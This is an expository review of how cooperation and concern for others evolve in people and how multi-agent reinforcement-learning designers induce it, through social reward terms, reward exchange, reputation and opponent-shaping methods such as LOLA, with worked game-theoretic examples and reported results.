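Visible preferences do not help fair-minded people if selfish people can easily learn to fake them. Each time a mimic meets someone who appears trustworthy, the mimic keeps the 1 that a truly fair-minded person would give up. The signal therefore protects fair-minded people only if mimics lose more than 1 per meeting by faking it. Frank thought that some emotional expressions, such as blushing, are hard enough to fake.

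Checking a partner's character may also take effort. Suppose a fair-minded person can learn for certain whether a partner is fair-minded, but checking reduces her payoff by 0.25. If x is the share of fair-minded people, checking everyone brings her 2x − 0.25 on average and trusting everyone brings 3x − 1, so checking is worthwhile only while x is below 75%. Above that level, people stop checking and cheats do better. Below it, people check and cheats do worse, unless fair-minded people are very rare. The population settles at 75% fair-minded and 25% selfish. Frank also expected honest and dishonest people to coexist, because cheats do well when nobody checks for them.

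Visibility favours only some kinds of concern for others. In the donation game, a selfish partner who sees that Anna is an unconditional altruist still does best by defecting. Alger explains that a fixed concern for others is worth displaying only in games where one person's effort makes the other's effort more worthwhile. In games where it makes the other's effort less worthwhile, selection favours spite.

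One of her examples is fishing in a shared lake, where each player's payoff is

(10 + k × other's effort) × own effort − (own effort)²,

with k = −1/2, because each person's fishing leaves less for the other. Two selfish players each choose an effort of 4 and get 16. Now suppose one of them is visibly spiteful and gives the other's payoff a weight of −1/2. The spiteful player fishes harder, at 4.52, and the selfish player cuts back to 3.87 in response. The spiteful player gets 16.02, slightly more than two selfish players get, and the selfish one gets 14.98.

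In this game the evolutionarily stable weight on the other person's payoff is k / (2 − k), which is −0.2 for the lake. If effort is instead a contribution to teamwork, with k = 1/2, the stable weight is +1/3. The next table shows how each population would fare.

| | Payoff if everyone is selfish | Stable weight w | Payoff if everyone has that weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared lake, k = −1/2 | 16 | −0.2 | 15.6 |
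| Teamwork, k = 1/2 | 44.4 | +1/3 | 46.9 |

The commitment argument can explain altruism among people who work together, but it also predicts that people who compete for the same resources will evolve to harm each other, leaving everyone somewhat worse off. It works only if people can read each other's preferences accurately. Participants in anonymous experiments cannot do this, though they may have preferences that evolved in settings where people could.

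### When like meets like

Cooperators can do well even if nobody can recognise them, provided that they meet each other more often than they would by chance. This happens when partners have often acquired their preferences from the same source, such as a parent, a teacher or a religious community. Alger and Weibull measure this tendency with an index of assortativity, σ, which is the probability that a member of a rare type meets another member of that type. It is 0 if people meet at random and 1 if they meet only their own type.

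For siblings who each copy the preference of one parent, chosen at random, σ is 1/2. A child with a rare preference usually has only one parent who shares it, and a sibling has an even chance of copying that parent.

Suppose a few cooperators appear in a population of defectors. Each meets another cooperator with probability σ and gets 2, and otherwise gets −1. The defectors almost always meet each other and get 0. The cooperators therefore spread when 2σ − (1 − σ) > 0, which means σ > 1/3. If a few defectors appear among cooperators instead, they get 3(1 − σ) on average while the cooperators get 2, so they fail to spread under the same condition. In general, selection favours cooperation when

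σ > c/b.

This has the same form as Hamilton's rule, with σ in place of r. Because of assortment, members of a cooperative type receive part of the benefits their type provides.

The same calculation leads to the Kantian preference described earlier, in which people partly consider what would happen if everyone acted as they do. Take any game in which almost everyone chooses y, and suppose that a few newcomers choose x. A newcomer meets a resident with probability 1 − σ and another newcomer with probability σ, and so averages

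(1 − σ) × π(x, y) + σ × π(x, x).

This is the utility of a Kantian whose degree of morality κ equals σ. Residents with that preference already make the choice that would bring a rare newcomer the highest payoff, so a newcomer can at best match them by acting the same way. Alger and Weibull prove that, under fairly general conditions, this makes the preference evolutionarily stable. Purely selfish people are at a disadvantage wherever σ is above 0 and their different behaviour lowers their payoff.

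How far this explains kindness to strangers depends on how assorted people's encounters are. If people meet siblings a share s of the time and otherwise meet random strangers, σ averages s/2, and cooperation in the donation game requires two thirds of meetings to be with siblings. That figure assumes that people cannot tell siblings from strangers. If they can, selection should make them Kantian with siblings and selfish with strangers. Shared culture could raise σ among unrelated people, but Alger and Weibull take the matching process as given, so their theorem does not establish how high σ was for most people in the past.

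### Competition between groups

Selfish members usually do better than cooperative members of the same group, but a group with many cooperators may do better than one with few. Suppose there are two groups of 100 people. Everyone plays the donation game once with a random member of their own group, and each person's number of offspring is 1 plus their payoff.

| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
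|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators at first | 80 of 100 (80%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Offspring per cooperator | 2.4 | 0.6 | 2.04 |
| Offspring per defector | 3.4 | 1.6 | 1.96 |
| Cooperators in the next generation | 192 of 260 (74%) | 12 of 140 (9%) | 204 of 400 (51%) |

Cooperators become a smaller share of each group, but their share of the whole population rises slightly because the group with more cooperators grows faster. If the groups stayed separate, defectors would eventually take over both. The advantage lasts only if new groups keep forming with different shares of cooperators.

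A little migration between the groups is enough to remove cooperators' overall advantage. If migration left the groups with 70% and 30% cooperators, cooperators would average 0.74 offspring above the baseline and defectors 1.26, so cooperation would decline overall.

Some theorists use competition between groups to explain strong reciprocity, the tendency to reward and punish others even at a net loss. In a model by Herbert Gintis, groups sometimes face wars, famines or other disasters that could destroy them. Members who may soon die have little reason to protect a relationship or a reputation, so self-interested cooperation breaks down when the group needs it most. Groups with many strong reciprocators survive more often, but selfish members still do better within each group, so the two types coexist. Fehr and Henrich see this coexistence as an advantage of the model, because in many experiments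 40–60% of people repay kindness and a similar share never do.

People marry and move between groups, so groups may not differ enough genetically for group selection to work. Fehr and Henrich accept that this makes genetic group selection unlikely in humans, but they argue that groups can stay culturally different despite migration if newcomers copy what most people around them do. In a model by Henrich and Boyd, even a very weak tendency to copy the majority can stabilise a custom of cooperating and punishing those who do not. Once the custom is common, genes that help people avoid punishment can spread within the group by ordinary individual selection.

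Punishment matters in these models because punishers lose little once punishment has made defection rare. A cooperator gives up 1 unit of payoff in every encounter, however many others cooperate. Someone who gives up 3 units to punish each defection loses an average of only 0.03 per encounter if defections occur 1% of the time. Selection against punishers within the group is then weak, and competition between groups can outweigh it. In a simulation by Boyd, Gintis, Bowles and Richerson, cultural group selection could sustain cooperation in large groups when people punished defectors, but not when they only cooperated.

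Fehr and Fischbacher (2005), in *Human Altruism*, also conclude that theories based on genes alone cannot explain important patterns in human altruism. Critics such as the biologist Stuart West reply that group selection is another way of doing the same calculation as Hamilton's theory, rather than an alternative to it. The example above supports them on this point, because its two groups favour cooperation only by making individuals more likely to meet their own type. A cooperator meets another cooperator 68% of the time, while a defector meets a cooperator 32% of the time. The difference of 0.36 is just above c/b, and with migration it falls to 0.16.

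This equivalence does not make the cultural models wrong, because something must still keep similar individuals together, and imitation is a plausible explanation. But whether groups differed enough, and displaced each other often enough, is a historical question. Fehr and Henrich call their conclusions preliminary because researchers know so little about early human societies.

### Is one-shot generosity a mistake?

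Generosity to strangers may need no special process to explain it if it is a side effect of living among people one knows. On this view, our ancestors lived in small groups where they met the same people repeatedly and gossip spread quickly. Kindness and anger benefited people in those groups, and people still feel them in an anonymous laboratory, even though they gain nothing from them there. Fehr and Henrich call this the maladaptation hypothesis and argue against it on several grounds.

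People adapt quickly to the situation, for example by cooperating more when they expect to meet again. When experimenters made rewarding and punishing five times as expensive, people immediately did less of both, and their partners expected this and cooperated less. In an ultimatum game with one responder, the responder rejected offers of 20% in 80% of cases. When five responders competed, each rejected such offers only 15% of the time, since one person's refusal would no longer hurt the proposer. Blind anger would not explain this difference, because responders who believed that all the others would refuse rejected low offers as often as a lone responder did.

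Participants also seem to believe their instructions. After a series of one-shot public goods games, 96% of 120 people said they had assumed they would meet new partners each round and remain anonymous.

Fehr and Henrich also dispute the view that ancestral humans rarely met strangers. Among the !Kung, foragers in the Kalahari, adults with grown children had about 24 exchange partners each, some up to 200 km away, and could easily meet more than a thousand people while visiting them. In severe droughts, bands that rarely met gathered at the few remaining water holes. Aboriginal Australians had elaborate rituals for admitting strangers to a camp, and often killed those who did not perform them. Treating every stranger as a future friend would have been very dangerous. Chimpanzees, which also live in small groups with repeated encounters, attack strangers and show nothing like strong reciprocity.

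This evidence counts strongly against the idea that people cannot tell one-shot encounters from repeated ones. It counts less against the idea that they can tell the difference but still start from some goodwill, because people can cooperate less with strangers than with friends and still cooperate with strangers. Fehr and Henrich reply that anyone who has evolved to defect when another meeting is unlikely should certainly defect when it is impossible. But this assumes that people always know how likely another meeting is.

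Delton, Krasnow, Cosmides and Tooby (2011) simulated the evolution of agents that received unreliable clues about whether an encounter was one-shot or repeated. The agents evolved to cooperate even when the clues pointed to a single encounter, because cooperating by mistake in a one-shot encounter did far less harm to an agent than defecting by mistake in a repeated one.

In the donation game, suppose Anna puts a probability ρ on meeting Ben repeatedly, with δ = 0.9, and knows that he would then cooperate until she defected. If they meet only once, she loses 1 by helping. If they meet repeatedly, she loses 17 by refusing, because she gets 3 instead of 20. She does better by helping whenever 17ρ > 1 − ρ, or ρ > 1/18, so she should help even if she is 94% sure that she will never see him again. On this account, generosity to apparent strangers was not a mistake even in the past, and it could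 have evolved among people who met many strangers.

The result depends on how unforgiving Ben is. If he plays tit-for-tat, Anna can refuse at first and return to cooperating if they meet again. Refusing then loses her only 1.7 on average in a repeated relationship, so she should help only if ρ is above about 37%. The model explains helping strangers better than it explains paying to punish someone who harmed a third party. It cannot easily explain why someone would stay generous after learning for certain that the relationship is over.

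David Rand and his colleagues proposed the social heuristics hypothesis, which holds that people who usually gain by cooperating learn during their own lives to do it intuitively, and adjust their response to the situation when they deliberate. People in a one-shot game should therefore cooperate more when they have little time to think. Rand, Greene and Nowak reported this pattern in 2012, in public goods games where some participants had to decide within ten seconds and others had to wait.

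Later tests have mostly gone against the prediction. In 2017 Bouwmeester and colleagues combined replications from 21 laboratories. Counting everyone, people under time pressure contributed 0.4 percentage points less than those who had to wait. In the original data, also counting everyone, they had contributed 8.6 points more. When the researchers excluded people who broke the time limits, those under pressure contributed about 10 points more. But this excluded two thirds of the people under pressure, and the third who answered in time may already have been more cooperative or more confused. A 2016 meta-analysis by Rand had found that intuition increased cooperation where people had nothing to gain by it. In 2020 Kvarven and colleagues examined 82 experiments and found a smaller effect, which disappeared when they excluded six experiments that encouraged participants to rely on emotion.

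These failures are evidence against the claim that haste makes people generous, but habits may still matter in ways that a ten-second time limit does not reveal. In the repeated games that Dal Bó and Fréchette surveyed, people cooperated less in very short games as they gained experience. This decline could come from people gradually dropping an everyday habit of cooperating, or from early confusion about the payoffs.

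### Self-serving origins

Even if concern for others spread because it benefited those who had it, it need not be self-interest. The benefit would explain why people have the concern, but it need not be what they want when they act on it. Frank's argument works only if they want something else. If Anna were honest only because honesty benefited her, she would cheat whenever she was sure of getting away with it, and anyone who could read her motives would avoid her. Her conscience benefits her only because she obeys it without first working out what she will gain.

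*Contractualist Moral Cognition* describes a related theory by André and colleagues. People compete for partners, so they do better if those who cooperate with them have no cause to regret it. On this theory, the moral sense evolved as a way for people to weigh short-term gains against the long-term harm of a bad reputation, by looking for terms that benefit both sides. Someone with such a moral sense may want a fair agreement for its own sake, even though the moral sense evolved because it helped her ancestors attract partners.

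A self-serving origin does not guarantee that people help out of concern for others, either. Delton's agents needed only a tendency to help, which in people could be sympathy, a sense of duty or habit. Selection depends on what people do, so it cannot favour one motive over another when both lead to the same choices. Alger and Weibull's theorem has the same limit, because it rules out only preferences that make people act differently from a Kantian with κ = σ. In a population that played only the donation game, with σ = 1/2, an altruist with w = 1/2 would cooperate as reliably as that Kantian and have as many successors.

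## Reward terms that make learning agents care about others

Designers of artificial agents can write concern for others into the reward instead of waiting for selection to favour it. Two reinforcement learners rewarded only for their own payoffs in the donation game end up defecting. If the designer adds half of the other agent's payoff to each agent's reward, cooperating becomes the better choice, as it is for an altruist with w = 0.5. The same learning algorithm then moves both agents towards cooperation. The method is less reliable in games where cooperating takes many steps and agents must first discover how to do it.

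### Dilemmas that unfold over time

In the donation game, cooperation is a single choice. In 2017, Joel Leibo and colleagues extended social dilemmas to longer courses of action (reviewed in Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023, *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*). In a sequential social dilemma, agents act many times in a shared world, and cooperation and defection are whole policies. If each agent follows the policy that is best for itself, all of them end up worse off than if they had all cooperated.

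Most of the research uses two games played on a grid, with small variations. In Clean Up, agents get a reward of 1 for each apple they eat. Apples grow only while a nearby river is clean enough, and waste keeps building up in it. Any agent can clean the river, but cleaning earns nothing and takes time away from eating apples. This makes Clean Up a public goods game in which agents contribute work. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when there are other apples nearby, and never grow back once a patch is empty. An agent that eats the last apple in a patch gets a reward of 1, and everyone loses the apples that would have grown there.

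Agents that learn independently, each from its own reward, do badly in both games. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, found that groups of five such agents scored a total of 0 in Clean Up and about 400 in Harvest, the result of picking apples as fast as they can. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, added agents to Harvest one at a time. Groups of two to four kept the patches alive, but groups of five to seven stripped them. An agent gets the whole benefit of an apple it eats but shares the loss of future apples with the others, so it has less reason to hold back in a larger group.

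Agents can fail to cooperate even when cooperating is in their own interest. Willis and colleagues also tried a game with several kinds of mushroom, in which eating one kind rewards everybody and makes more of that kind grow. Agents would have earned more in the long run by eating it. But those that started training in a full group almost always ate the kind that rewarded only the eater, because the benefits of cooperating came too late for them to learn the connection.

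### Adding a social term to the reward

The general recipe is

total reward = environment reward + intrinsic reward.

The designer adds the intrinsic reward as a term, and the learning algorithm treats it like any other reward. The designer needs the term only during training, and the trained policy does not have to calculate anything about other agents' welfare.

Agents eat apples at different moments, so comparing their rewards at a single step would say little about who is better off. Designers therefore often compare running totals in which older rewards gradually fade:

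new total = η × old total + latest reward.

Wang and colleagues set η at 0.975, which means that an apple counts for half as much after about 27 steps.

The table shows four common terms. Most of them copy the human preferences described earlier.

| Term | Intrinsic reward | What the agent needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reward | w × others' average total | Others' rewards |
| Inequity aversion | −α × average amount behind − β × average amount ahead | Others' rewards |
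| Social value orientation | −w × difference between target angle and actual angle | Others' rewards |
| Reputation | −α × amount below the average contribution − β × amount above it | Others' contributions |

The simplest way to make a learning agent care about others is to share reward. At the extreme, every agent receives the same team reward, which removes the conflict of interest but makes learning harder. An agent is rewarded for apples it had no part in producing, and may learn to do nothing while others work.

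In 2018 Edward Hughes and other researchers at DeepMind used inequity aversion to produce cooperation in Clean Up. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) explains that a dislike of being ahead was enough to produce this cooperation. Suppose one agent's running total is 10, the other four have 4 each, and β, the weight on this dislike, is 0.05. The leading agent loses 0.05 × 6 = 0.3 at every step until the gap narrows. It can narrow the gap by cleaning, since the others then eat more and it eats less.

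In some versions of Harvest, an agent can fire a beam that lowers its own reward by 1 and the target's by 50. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) point out in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* that an agent that dislikes being behind has a reason to fire at whoever is ahead. This may deter overharvesting, but when their inequity-averse agents could see each other's true rewards, they either nearly stopped harvesting or fired at one another, and the group's average total reward was −1,935.

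The version of social value orientation that Kevin McKee and colleagues published in 2020 rewards an agent for keeping a target ratio between everyone else's average reward and its own. The ratio is expressed as an angle whose tangent is the others' average divided by the agent's own. An agent with a target of 45° therefore prefers equal rewards, whereas a person at 45° on the usual psychological scale wants the largest total. Hughes and colleagues report that groups whose members had different targets earned more in Clean Up than groups whose members shared one.

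Altruism and fairness can also go into one formula. Mohamed and colleagues describe a design called AFP, which applies a function of this kind to the rewards that agents expect in future. A standard form for two agents is

U = [(1 − w) × ownᵖ + w × otherᵖ]^(1/p).

With p = 1 this is a weighted average, and a lower p gives more importance to the agent who has less. For example, with w = 1/2 and p = −1, the result is 5 if each agent gets 5, but only 3.2 if one gets 8 and the other gets 2. In two sequential dilemmas, AFP agents earned more in total than inequity-averse agents and divided it more equally.

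### Reputation as a reward

An agent may learn to protect its reputation because a good one brings more help later. Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether agents learn this through Q-learning, a method in which an agent estimates how much reward each action will bring in each situation. Ten agents played donation games with random partners, and a central observer assigned reputations using the stern judging norm. Even when help was worth ten times what the helper gave up, only about 40% of choices were cooperative. When it was worth five times as much, the agents did hardly better than under a useless norm, although a model based on imitation predicts about 70% cooperation. Mutual defection is an equilibrium even under a good norm, and these agents usually settled into it.

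Anastassacos and colleagues got better results by adding some agents that always followed the norm and by giving the learners an intrinsic reward for how well their own strategy would do against itself. This reward has the same form as Alger and Weibull's Kantian preference. *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment* (Orzan, Acar and colleagues, 2024) used a weighted average of the actual reward and the self-play reward. One of its games is this report's donation game with 4 added to every payoff, so the Kantian threshold of one third applies to the weight on self-play. The agents had only a noisy estimate of how much a contribution would produce. This uncertainty reduced cooperation even in games where contributing was best for everyone, and both the self-play reward and an effective reputation norm increased cooperation again.

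The reputation term in the table more directly makes a poor reputation unpleasant in itself. Hughes and colleagues gave their agents an α between 2.4 and 3.0 and a β between 0.16 and 0.20. With α = 2.7 and β = 0.18, an agent that cleans 2 units less than the group's average loses 5.4, while one that cleans 2 units more loses 0.36. The second, smaller penalty represents a dislike of being taken advantage of. The formula resembles inequity aversion, but it compares contributions instead of earnings.

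The researchers compared these agents with people playing the same game. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (McKee, Hughes and colleagues, 2021), an earlier account of the experiment, describes the method in detail. The researchers divided 120 participants into groups of five, and each group played Clean Up 14 times. In seven games, every player had a different colour and everyone could see how much each had recently cleaned. In the remaining seven, the other players all looked alike and people could see only their own contributions. The researchers also trained 120 artificial agents for each condition, and scrambled the information about contributions in the anonymous games.

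Both people and artificial agents cleaned and earned significantly more when contributors were identifiable. In both cases, players took turns at the river instead of each looking after a separate stretch, and groups with more consistent turn-taking earned more. Hughes and colleagues suggest that turn-taking is easier to learn, because a player in the orchard who sees a cleaner leave the river will soon see fewer apples.

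The match in turn-taking is impressive because the reward has no term for taking turns. The effect of anonymity is less surprising, because the researchers gave the agents a motive that depends on seeing contributions and then removed that information. People may have had other motives, since they stayed in the same group from game to game and could give up 4 points to take 40 from another player. A free rider who could be identified therefore also risked retaliation. Hughes and colleagues accept that other mechanisms might explain the human results.

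They also argue that the agents did not have a pure taste for altruism, because by the end of training the intrinsic reward was tiny compared with the reward from apples. They think the term mainly steers learning towards behaviour that agents would not otherwise discover. But the small size of the penalty is weak evidence for this. A fine that everybody avoids raises very little money, yet people might stop complying if it were abolished. A better test would be to remove the term from trained agents and continue training them.

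### Evolving the terms

Wang and colleagues used simulated evolution to choose the social term. Each agent had a policy, learned by reinforcement, and a small neural network that computed an intrinsic reward from every agent's recent rewards. Evolution copied successful reward networks with small mutations, which changed them more slowly than learning changed the policies. Each game had five agents from a population of 50.

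When each agent had its own reward network and met random partners, the evolved agents did no better than selfish learners in Clean Up and only moderately better in Harvest. The networks that spread were the ones that increased their own agent's earnings, as one would expect from the argument about hidden preferences and random matching.

Two changes produced cooperation. In the first, the researchers grouped agents by how much they had recently cleaned, so the most cooperative played together. Sorted agents did very well if they had reward networks, but sorting made no difference without them. In the second, the researchers kept partners random and gave all five players in a game the same reward network. They still selected policies by individual earnings, but selected reward networks by the total earnings of the groups that used them. This worked as well as either sorting or hand-designed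 inequity aversion.

The evolved reward terms differed between the games. In Clean Up, a simple network was enough, and Wang and colleagues interpret it as rewarding an agent when other agents receive rewards. The network that evolved in Harvest was more complicated, perhaps because agents also had to respond to overharvesting.

The researchers designed selection to act on the group's total earnings. Their experiment therefore shows that evolution can find a suitable form of concern for others when the group's success determines which forms spread, but not that such concern would arise if each designer wanted their own agent to earn the most.

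### How much self-interest an agent can keep

A weight that produces cooperation in one game may be too small in another. Willis and colleagues compare games using reward exchange, in which every agent agrees to keep a share s of its reward and divide the rest equally among the others. The self-interest level of a game is the largest s at which every agent still prefers to cooperate, whatever the others do.

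In the donation game, Anna's reward after the exchange is

s × own payoff + (1 − s) × Ben's payoff.

By cooperating she changes this by −s + 3(1 − s) = 3 − 4s, which is positive when s is below 3/4. The self-interest level is therefore three quarters, though at exactly that share she is indifferent. For any cost and benefit, the limit is

s = b / (b + c).

An agent that keeps three quarters of its reward and gives the rest to the other agent values the other's payoff at one third of its own, which is the same threshold as for altruism. In the four-person public goods game with a return of 0.4, contributing a token changes a player's reward after the exchange by 0.4 − s, where s is the share each player keeps. Players can therefore keep at most 40% if contributing is not to lower their reward. If every agent in a group of n keeps 1/n, they all receive the same team reward, so the self-interest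 level of a social dilemma is at least 1/n.

Willis and colleagues could not calculate the level for Clean Up and Harvest, so they estimated it by training. They began with seven selfish agents, gradually reduced s, and looked for the largest s at which the group's total was not significantly below the best they had measured. The table gives average totals from five training runs.

| Share kept, s | Harvest | Clean Up |
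|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 295 | 3,646 |
| 0.29 | 540 | 4,173 |
| 0.25 | 510 | 4,613 |
| 0.22 | 524 | 4,289 |

The estimated self-interest level is between 0.29 and 0.33 for Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 for Clean Up. At the lower end of each range, an agent values another agent's apple at 0.4 times its own in Harvest and half its own in Clean Up. These dilemmas are harder than the donation game, where valuing another agent's reward at one third of its own is enough.

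The estimates depend on where training starts. Agents that had only played alone learned to cooperate at a slightly higher s than agents that had already learned to play selfishly in a group. Willis and colleagues deliberately started with the selfish agents, the harder case, because they wanted a value of s at which agents can escape mutual defection.

Agents can agree to exchange rewards without any change in what they value. After training with reward exchange in the game Clean Up, one agent cleaned full-time and ate no apples, but received a share of the other agents' rewards. If the others had valued its welfare without sharing their rewards, it would have ended with no reward.

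### Doing without sight of others' rewards

Most of these terms require agents to know each other's rewards. Researchers can provide that information in a simulation, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it is rarely available in real systems. Mohamed and colleagues instead had each agent learn to predict its own reward from what it saw and did, then use the same predictor to estimate other agents' rewards from what happened to them. An agent that has earned a reward of 10 by going through a door can infer that another agent at the door has gained something.

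This was enough for cooperation in a game called Escape Room. With five agents, three must pull a lever at the same time, losing 1 point each, so that the other two can leave and get 10 points each. Selfish agents never learned to pull the lever. The best groups using their own predictions reached the maximum total of 17, as did groups that saw the true rewards.

In Clean Up, the most productive agents saw the true rewards and had a shared-reward term. A group of five of these agents ate 1,530 apples, but the poorest agent got nothing, and two agents did 96% of the cleaning. Inequity-averse agents that relied on their own predictions produced about 12% less, but each did about a fifth of the cleaning and ate about a fifth of the apples.

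These agents also did better than inequity-averse agents that saw the true rewards. An agent that has just eaten looks richer than one that has just cleaned, even though the cleaner will soon have apples too. When the penalty for being ahead was strong, agents that saw the true rewards stopped eating. The more successful agents also used an estimate of each agent's future rewards, so they did not treat a cleaner as poor.

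In Harvest, which was harder, agents using their own predictions earned twice as much as selfish agents but less than agents with access to true rewards. When agents in Clean Up and Harvest could see only part of the map, cooperation collapsed in the inequity-averse version because it compared estimates of future earnings from positions with different surroundings. A version that used the predictions to adjust learning, instead of adding them to the reward, continued to cooperate.

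The method still gives each agent everything the others observe and do during training, and in most of the experiments the same events were worth the same reward to every agent. When two of the five agents in Clean Up valued apples twice as much as the others did, the predictions were wrong. The agents still cooperated, but they did not give more apples to the two that valued them more.

### Who sets the weights

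Researchers usually choose α, β or w by trying many settings and keeping whichever works best, but deciding what counts as best is a value judgment. Mohamed and colleagues selected their agents in Clean Up once by total return and once by Nash welfare, a measure based on the geometric mean, which falls when some agents get much less than others. Agents that saw the true rewards came out ahead on total return, while those that used their own predictions came out ahead on Nash welfare. A designer who checked only the total would have judged the group in which one agent got nothing to be the most successful.

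Mehta and Shah (2026), in *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, tried to use human data to set the weight of a guilt penalty for artificial agents. They used data from 40 participants who had chosen between a safe payment and a gamble, sometimes for both themselves and a partner. They estimated how much more unhappy participants felt about a partner's bad result when they had made the choice than when the partner had. They then trained pairs of agents on similar choices. If an agent gambled and its partner received less than the gamble's average payoff, the agent lost reward equal to the shortfall multiplied by the guilt weight.

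| Guilt weight | Safe choices |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 15% |
| 1 | 40% |
| 1.118, estimated from people | 46% |
| Human participants | 48% |

The close match with people is only weak evidence that the estimated weight is right. The estimate's standard error was 7.39, so a 95% confidence interval would run from about −13 to 16, and Mehta and Shah report that the effect was not statistically significant (p = 0.44). They trained the agents only once for each weight, so the difference in results between weights of 1 and 1.118 could be due to chance. The agents with the estimated weight had the lowest total return of the four groups. Copying human caution is a different goal from making a group better off. A designer who takes weights from people also has to decide which people to copy.

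### Exploitation and conditional generosity

The training experiments usually give every agent the same kind of social reward. But a defector can exploit an agent with a fixed w above 1/3 as easily as it can exploit a human altruist. Inequity aversion gives some protection, but only if the agent can still adjust its behaviour when it meets a new partner.

Willis and colleagues mixed selfish and cooperative policies in Harvest to measure this problem. Each additional cooperator increased the group's total reward, but an agent earned more with the selfish policy however many others cooperated. Exchanging rewards would remove much of that gain, but only for agents that had agreed to the exchange. Du and colleagues therefore list cooperation with unfamiliar partners as a separate challenge, in which an agent must cooperate with partners that reciprocate and resist those that try to exploit it.

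One response is to make generosity depend on the partner. Hughes and colleagues describe agents that receive an intrinsic reward for being about as "nice" as the agents around them, which makes them conditional cooperators. In 2024, Fanqi Kong and colleagues proposed LASE ("Learning to balance Altruism and Self-interest based on Empathy"), which adjusts to each partner separately. A LASE agent gives away part of its reward, with more going to agents whose actions benefit it.

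A LASE agent judges Ben's friendliness by comparing the reward it expects after his action with the average it would expect across all the actions he could have taken. It weights each action by how likely he was to take it, which it estimates by considering the situation from his position. If Ben was equally likely to cooperate or defect in the donation game, his choice was worth 1.5 to the agent on average, so cooperating counts as 1.5 better than expected and defecting as 1.5 worse.

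Such gifts can influence even a selfish partner. If Anna returns more than 1 of the 3 she receives whenever Ben cooperates, and nothing when he defects, cooperating increases his reward. She still gains as long as she returns less than 3. Ben needs no social term in his reward, but he must learn that her gifts depend on what he does.

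## Getting reward-maximising agents to cooperate

A selfish Ben will help Anna if her gifts leave him better off than if he didn't, so designers can get agents to cooperate without making them care about others. Designers can keep each agent's reward selfish and train the agents to anticipate how others will learn from their behaviour. They can also let agents pay each other or sign binding contracts.

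### Why independent learners defect

In the repeated donation game, two self-regarding players can sustain cooperation when δ is at least one third. Artificial agents that learn independently usually fail to do so, even if they can remember the previous round and so could learn tit-for-tat. Each adjusts its policy as if the other's were fixed, although the other agent is learning too.

Suppose Ben helps in a share h of rounds. Anna returns each favour with probability r and never helps after a refusal. In a long game, their average payoffs per round are

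Anna: h(3 − r)

Ben: h(3r − 1)

Many learning algorithms estimate the gradient, the rate at which an agent's payoff changes as its policy changes, and then change the policy slightly in the direction that increases the payoff. If h is fixed, Anna's payoff rises as r falls, because each favour she returns lowers her payoff by 1. Ben's payoff rises with h only while r is above one third.

Suppose r starts at 0.8 and h at 0.5, and each update changes an agent's policy by 0.1 times its gradient. By the fifth update, Ben has learned to help in every round. Anna returns fewer favours with each update, and by the tenth she returns none. By the nineteenth, Ben has stopped helping as well, and both get 0. Anna's learning removed Ben's reason to help, but her gradient didn't include that loss because it was calculated as if Ben's policy would stay the same.

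### Anticipating the other agent's learning

*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) proposed LOLA, a learning rule that takes this loss into account. LOLA was an early example of opponent shaping, in which an agent chooses its actions for their effect on what another agent learns.

Let θ₁ and θ₂ stand for Anna's and Ben's policies, and V₁ and V₂ for their expected payoffs. A naive learner in Anna's place tries to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA agent tries to increase its payoff after Ben's next learning step:

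V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η × ∂V₂/∂θ₂.

Here η is the size of Ben's step. The step depends on Anna's policy, because her behaviour affects which changes benefit Ben. If the step is small, LOLA adds the following term to Anna's usual gradient:

η × (∂V₁/∂θ₂) × (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂).

The first derivative measures how much Anna gains when Ben's policy changes. The second measures how changing Anna's policy alters the direction in which Ben learns.

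In the example, these derivatives are 3 − r and 3. If r = 0.2, h = 0.5 and η = 0.1, Anna's usual gradient is −0.5, and the extra term is 0.1 × 2.8 × 3 = 0.84. The total is 0.34, so she now learns to return more favours. But if both continue to learn, r hovers around only one third, just enough to keep Ben helping most of the time. Anna averages about 2.1 per round and Ben about 0.

Two LOLA agents treat each other better. Foerster and colleagues tested them in a repeated prisoner's dilemma that becomes a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1 if we add 2 to every payoff. Each policy had five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The table gives average payoffs per round on this scale, where full cooperation gives each agent a payoff of 1.

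| Pair | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Naive and naive | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| LOLA and naive | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| LOLA and LOLA | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| LOLA and second-order LOLA | 0.86 | 0.83 |

Pairs of LOLA agents mostly learned tit-for-tat. An agent earned more by using LOLA than by learning naively, whether its partner used LOLA or learned naively. A second-order agent, which assumes its partner uses LOLA, earned less against a LOLA agent than another LOLA agent did. Foerster and colleagues did not rule out that other methods could exploit LOLA.

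In another game, a red and a blue agent collect coins of both colours. An agent gets 1 point for any coin it takes, but the other agent loses 2 points if the coin was its colour. Naive learners took every coin they could, which gives each agent an average of 0 points. About 80% of the coins that LOLA agents took were their own colour when they had direct access to each other's policies, and about 60% when they had to estimate those policies from behaviour.

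### How extortion can lead to cooperation

LOLA's success was puzzling, because anticipating a naive learner's next step seems to encourage exploitation. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) offered an explanation in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*. They trained "learning-aware" agents on long sequences of games in which naive partners updated their policies after every game. The learning-aware agents remembered the whole sequence and updated their own policies only at its end. The reward they maximised therefore included any benefit from changing what a partner learned.

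These agents learned to extort naive learners, returning just enough help to make it worthwhile for their partners to cooperate. They learned this even when they started out always defecting. An agent that always defects gets 0 from a partner that has learned to do the same, but it can earn more by teaching the partner that helping brings some help in return.

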